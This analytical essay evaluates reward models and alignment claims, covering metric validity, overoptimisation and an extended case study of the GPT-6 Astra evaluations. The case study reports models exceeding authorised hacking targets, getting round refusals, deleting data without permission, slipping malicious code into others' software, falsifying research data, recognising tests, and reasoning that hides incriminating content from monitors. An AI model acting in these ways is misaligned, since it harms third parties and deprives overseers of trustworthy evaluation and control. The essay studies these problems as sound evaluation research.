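| Claim | Metric that bears on it | Assumptions that link score to claim | Further evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system predicts which answer a person will choose | Accuracy on that person's unseen choices | The test resembles the choices the system will have to predict | Repeated choices, to estimate the ceiling; a comparison with a model that ignores the person | Accuracy stays the same when the system sees somebody else's history |
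| It reproduces the spread of views in a population | Divergence from people's answers, question by question | The sample represents the population, and enough people answered each question | Results for each group; a second sample of people | Predictions fit the population but not the groups within it |
| Its reward model is a good training signal for a given policy | Gain in true reward, or in fresh human ratings, after training that policy | The test uses the planned algorithm and amount of training | Results from rival reward models; accuracy on the policy's own answers | The learned reward rises while the ratings fall |
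| The trained policy serves people well in the tested setting | Regret, or users' outcomes where the true reward is unknown | The judges can recognise a good outcome, and harm has had time to appear | Checks of correctness; expert review; later follow-up | People approve of more answers but are no better off |
| It will do so in new settings | Regret in settings that the developer did not use in training | The test settings include the kinds of change that will occur | Tests in which values and their usual correlates conflict | Regret jumps when the usual best option disappears |
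| It has recovered what people value | Standardised reward distance in simulations; no single metric for real people | People have fairly stable values, and the choice model is right | Agreement between different methods; correct predictions after the situation changes | A reward with different implications fits the evidence equally well |
| It will avoid severe harm under strong optimisation | Worst-case regret at the planned strength of optimisation | The search for failures covers the severe ones, and the system behaves the same outside tests | Independent attempts to provoke failures; limits on what the system can do | One severe failure that testers can reproduce |

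### Predicting one person and a whole population

A system can predict one person's choices fairly well from what people generally like, as people could in early tests of empathy. An evaluator can detect this by giving the system another person's history. If accuracy doesn't fall, the system is predicting the average person.

Population averages can hide a similar mistake. If 90 per cent of younger people and 30 per cent of older people like an answer, and the groups are equally large, a model that predicts 60 per cent for everybody has zero divergence at the population level but is wrong by 30 percentage points for each group.

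A single reward for everybody can even contradict a preference that everybody shares. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes proofs that this can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, even if training finds the best possible weights. Suppose that 60 per cent of people like formal answers, 40 per cent dislike them, and everybody likes clear ones. The training data contain three kinds of comparison:

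- In 1,000 comparisons, one answer is one step more formal, and 60 per cent of people prefer it.
- In another 1,000, one answer is three steps more formal and one step clearer. Still only 60 per cent prefer it, because the others dislike the formality more than they like the clarity.
- In ten, the only difference is that one answer is one step clearer, and everybody prefers it.

Fitted to the first kind alone, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that an answer three steps more formal wins 77 per cent of the time. To account for the missing votes in the second kind, it gives clarity a negative weight. The best-fitting weights are about 0.33 for formality and −0.55 for clarity, so the learned reward penalises clarity even though everybody wants it. Its accuracy is 59.7 per cent, and no reward could score above 60.2 per cent on these data, so the mistake would hardly show in the accuracy figure.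 The paper also describes a training rule that respects both unanimous and majority preferences. The rule builds on Copeland's voting method, which ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win.

### Training signals, values and severe harm

A developer choosing a reward model for training usually predicts the result from a score that takes less compute to obtain. How accurate that prediction looks depends partly on the statistic used to judge it. For the six reward models that Ma and colleagues used in best-of-16 sampling, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the results was 0.26. The same rankings scored 0.92 on NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of the list. NDCG suits a developer who will use only the top-ranked reward model, but 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because two older benchmarks scored 0.66 and 0.70 with rank correlations of just 0.09.

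Benchmark scores are even weaker evidence about values. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested whether success on a standard benchmark predicts socially desirable preferences in a pool of 27 reward models and preference-trained policies, and found that it does not always do so. Its detailed results cover five strong reward models, because a weak one might fail the bias tests simply from a general lack of ability. A developer who wants to claim that a system has learned what people value therefore needs to test for those particular values.

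An average is the wrong statistic for severe harm. Even zero failures in 1,000 independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, which would allow 3,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. The trials also have to match the planned strength of optimisation. Frick and colleagues compare a reward model's result when it chooses from 32 answers with its best result at any sample size. If the result at 32 is lower, the reward model has been overoptimised, which happened to many reward models on one set of programming problems.

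### A developer reports 90 per cent accuracy

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on votes from its chatbot's users, tests the model on 2,000 held-out votes, and reports 90 per cent accuracy. The developer then announces that the model "has learned human preferences". Getting from the score to that announcement takes at least seven inferences.

1. *The reward model would do about as well on other votes from the same source.* This holds if the test contains no near-copies of training examples and the developer did not pick this model for its score on these votes. The sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points either way.
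2. *The votes reflect what the voters prefer.* This is uncertain. If voters make independent slips, a model can reach 90 per cent only if the same people would repeat at least 82 per cent of their choices. In the small repeat study described earlier, they repeated 68 per cent.
3. *The voters represent people in general.* This fails as stated, because most people do not use the chatbot and most users do not vote. It might hold for a claim about users who vote.
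4. *The reward model prefers answers for the reasons that people do.* The score is no evidence for this, since length or flattery could produce the same accuracy.
5. *It would rank the policy's future answers equally well.* The developer has not tested this. One of the reward models that Razin and colleagues trained fell from 76 per cent on public pairs to 59 per cent on the policy's own answers.
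6. *A policy trained on it would give people better answers.* This is plausible but unsupported. Accuracy predicted training results fairly well in some simulations and poorly in others, and this developer has not trained a policy.
7. *People value the answers they vote for.* This often holds for simple requests, but it failed when evaluators approved more wrong answers after training and when users liked a sycophantic update.

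The evidence supports only the first inference. The developer can say that the reward model picks the winner in about 90 per cent of new comparisons from the same source, which is useful for predicting such votes.

A reward model that scores 90 per cent may have been tested on easy pairs. In tests by Frick and colleagues in 2024, which left out ties, the most accurate judge, a group of language models, matched only 69 per cent of public votes, though newer models may do better. If 70 per cent of pairs contain an obviously bad answer, and the reward model gets 98 per cent of those right, it needs only 71 per cent on the others to average 90. A trained policy will rarely write obviously bad answers, so the 71 per cent is probably the better guide to how the reward model will perform in training.

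The developer could avoid some of these steps by testing the outcome directly. Salaudeen and colleagues follow the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen, who argued that a test can be valid for a practical use even if nobody agrees on which construct it measures. If accuracy on these votes reliably predicted the quality of policies trained by this developer, it would be a valid way for the developer to choose reward models, whatever the reasons for the rankings. That evidence would support the sixth inference without the fourth or fifth, but it would not show that the model has learned human preferences, because that claim is also about the reasons for the rankings.

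### Is the trained policy the only test?

Frick and colleagues argue that in principle "only the downstream LLM performance matters", meaning the performance of the language model that developers train with the reward model. A reward model exists to train that language model, and they see accuracy and the other scores as substitutes that take less compute than training it and measuring the result.

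Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who study how to infer rewards from behaviour, do not address that argument, but their conclusion is in effect a reply to it. They write that identifying only the best action "might not be very useful in practice". They want to recover rewards that still lead to good behaviour when optimised in a different environment.

Learner Z from the first section is better than learner Y when answer A is available, and Y is better by the same amount when it isn't, so the choice depends on whether A is available more than half the time. A developer who knows how often A will be available can decide by averaging each learner's regret over the two settings, as Frick and colleagues would recommend. If the developer doesn't know which answers will be available, they need to know how accurately each learner values all of them.

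The two positions therefore concern different claims. The trained policy's performance is the right test of whether a reward model suits that policy and whether the policy serves people in the tested setting. It is incomplete evidence about new settings and weak evidence that the system has learned what people value. Frick and colleagues accept part of this, since they limit their results to the language model and training method they used.

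Judging only the final policy can also lead a developer to throw away a good reward model. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that even a perfect reward model cannot make up for basic gaps in what a language model learned earlier in training. This doesn't matter for choosing what to deploy today, but it does if the developer plans to reuse the reward model with a better language model.

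Recovering the whole reward is not always possible, as the earlier example of the no-regret viewer showed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' positive result relies on the Boltzmann model, which they acknowledge does not capture the limits of human reasoning. When the full reward cannot be recovered, the best available evidence about new settings comes from testing the policy in many of them. These tests still measure performance, but over a much wider range of settings than the developer used in training.

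### Composite scores

*ABC-Align* (2026) used a simulation to measure accuracy, reward error and log-loss on 10,000 held-out pairs with known true labels. The three metrics showed consistent trends, so the main text reports only accuracy. Reporting one metric is reasonable for comparing training methods within one simulation, but the result doesn't establish that the metrics would agree elsewhere.

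When metrics disagree, a reader may want to average them. The table averages the ranks of the three learners from the first section. Rank 1 is best, and tied learners each get the average of the ranks they share.

| Learner | Regret | Divergence | Parameter error | Accuracy | Average of all four | Average without parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.13 | 1.83 |
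| Y | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.88 | 2.17 |
| Z | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Y ranks first when all four metrics are averaged, although it is the only learner that would give people the wrong answer. The ranking reverses if the average leaves out parameter error, which nobody can compute for real people. Neither average corresponds to any of the seven claims, so there is no way to tell which is right.

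Published scores can be just as sensitive to the weights. HealthBench grades medical answers against many criteria, and longer answers have more chances to satisfy them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below. Before the adjustment, the older GPT-5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9. Afterward, Astra leads by 58.3 to 56.5. Any adjustment above about 1.4 points per 500 characters would put Astra ahead, so which model ranks higher depends on how much a patient or doctor values brevity. OpenAI publishes both sets of scores and the average answer length, so readers can apply their own weight.

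A composite is easier to defend when researchers choose the weights to predict a stated outcome and then test the prediction on new cases. Frick and colleagues did the first part when they found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted the public vote better than its average. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) adjusts benchmarks to rank language models as a set of preferences would. Its target comes from reward models, which, as the paper acknowledges, may miss differences between people. The method also needs a benchmark that already correlates positively with the target. A composite fitted this way can support a claim about the outcome it predicts, but the fit doesn't show that its parts measure a single attribute. Separate scores, such as the six that Wang and colleagues report, are more useful for broader claims, with a minimum score for any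 area where failure would rule out a use.

### When the metric becomes a target

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are so similar that the two fields should learn from each other. The similarity is also a risk, because any metric becomes a reward model once someone trains a system to score well on it.

Using a metric to choose between models can make it less valid, even when nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer tests 50 reward models on the same 1,000 comparisons, and all of them have a true accuracy of 75 per cent. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 78 per cent by luck. The developer will pick that model and report 78 per cent, but it will get 75 per cent on new comparisons. Testing it on a second set that played no part in the choice would correct the figure.

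Training on the metric does more damage, because overoptimisation can make a score a poor measure of quality even if it was a good one before training. Training can raise a benchmark score without improving the underlying ability, which Salaudeen and colleagues compare to "teaching to the test" in schools. Truong and Koyejo expect the pressure to optimise for a benchmark to grow as investors, customers and regulators start to use it, because developers then have more to gain from a high score. They add that evaluators also have incentives to please their audience.

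One remedy is to keep part of the test separate from training. OpenAI did this for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacking system that had produced none of the training data. If a model resists familiar attacks much better than unfamiliar ones, it has learned to resist particular attacks rather than attacks in general.

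Keeping the test secret does not help if the model can recognise that it is being tested. When a model reasons during an evaluation about how it will be graded or monitored, OpenAI suggests treating that evaluation much like one the model saw in training. Good behaviour in such a test may show only how the model behaves when it expects to be graded.

### Testing a claim about GPT-6 Astra

Developers make claims about alignment when they release models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (3 September 2026), calls Astra "our most aligned model" and says that it is substantially better at understanding what users intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published the same day, claims more narrowly that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

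The evidence for the broad claim is partly about whether models stay within authorised bounds. Directly after mentioning user intent, the announcement cites a test in which models tackle very hard or impossible hacking problems, with an unauthorised target planted nearby. Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of runs and Astra in none. This is good evidence about staying within bounds on such problems. That is one part of understanding what users want, but a model could respect every boundary and still misread most requests.

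The narrower comparison has much better support. After Astra's training had finished, OpenAI built two tests in which models met a refusal or a warning during office work. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. For warnings, the figures were 64 per cent for Sol and 19 per cent for Astra. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Allowing for chance, the reduction is roughly 30 to 69 per cent.

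Comparing Astra with Sol assumes that the monitor works about equally well on both models, and OpenAI's results give a reason to doubt that. The monitor judged the models partly by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's is less likely to contain incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor was only 47 per cent as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, then the two models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI gives no sign that the difference was that large, and it notes that highly destructive actions are often visible without the reasoning.

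Astra's reasoning also mentioned a possible test more often than Sol's, in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks compared with 2.8 per cent. In tasks where neither model's reasoning did so, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. Test awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although a model's written reasoning can omit such awareness.

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, includes a more demanding claim. The April 2025 version lists "Value Alignment" as one of five claims that could help show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. The claim is that the model "consistently applies human values in novel settings (without any instructions)" and shows minimal signs of deception or scheming. Under the framework, evidence that testers can get the model to take harmful actions would count against this claim.

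The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra come close to that finding. The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra almost always followed a stated limit but failed more often when it had to infer one, as it would have to "without any instructions". An important weakness of this evidence is that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know whether it would act the same way if it believed the targets were real.

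Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found far less misbehaviour. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the effort setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

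This evidence supports the claim that Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol in most of the settings tested, but not the claim that Astra consistently applies human values in new settings. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of failures in these tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. A model that falls short of the framework's value-alignment claim can still be fit to release if other safeguards, such as human oversight or restricted permissions, are strong enough.

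The claim is also hard to test because the framework doesn't define "consistently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify the level of assurance required. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and will revise the framework. The revision could state how many failures, of what severity and in how many unfamiliar settings, would refute the claim.
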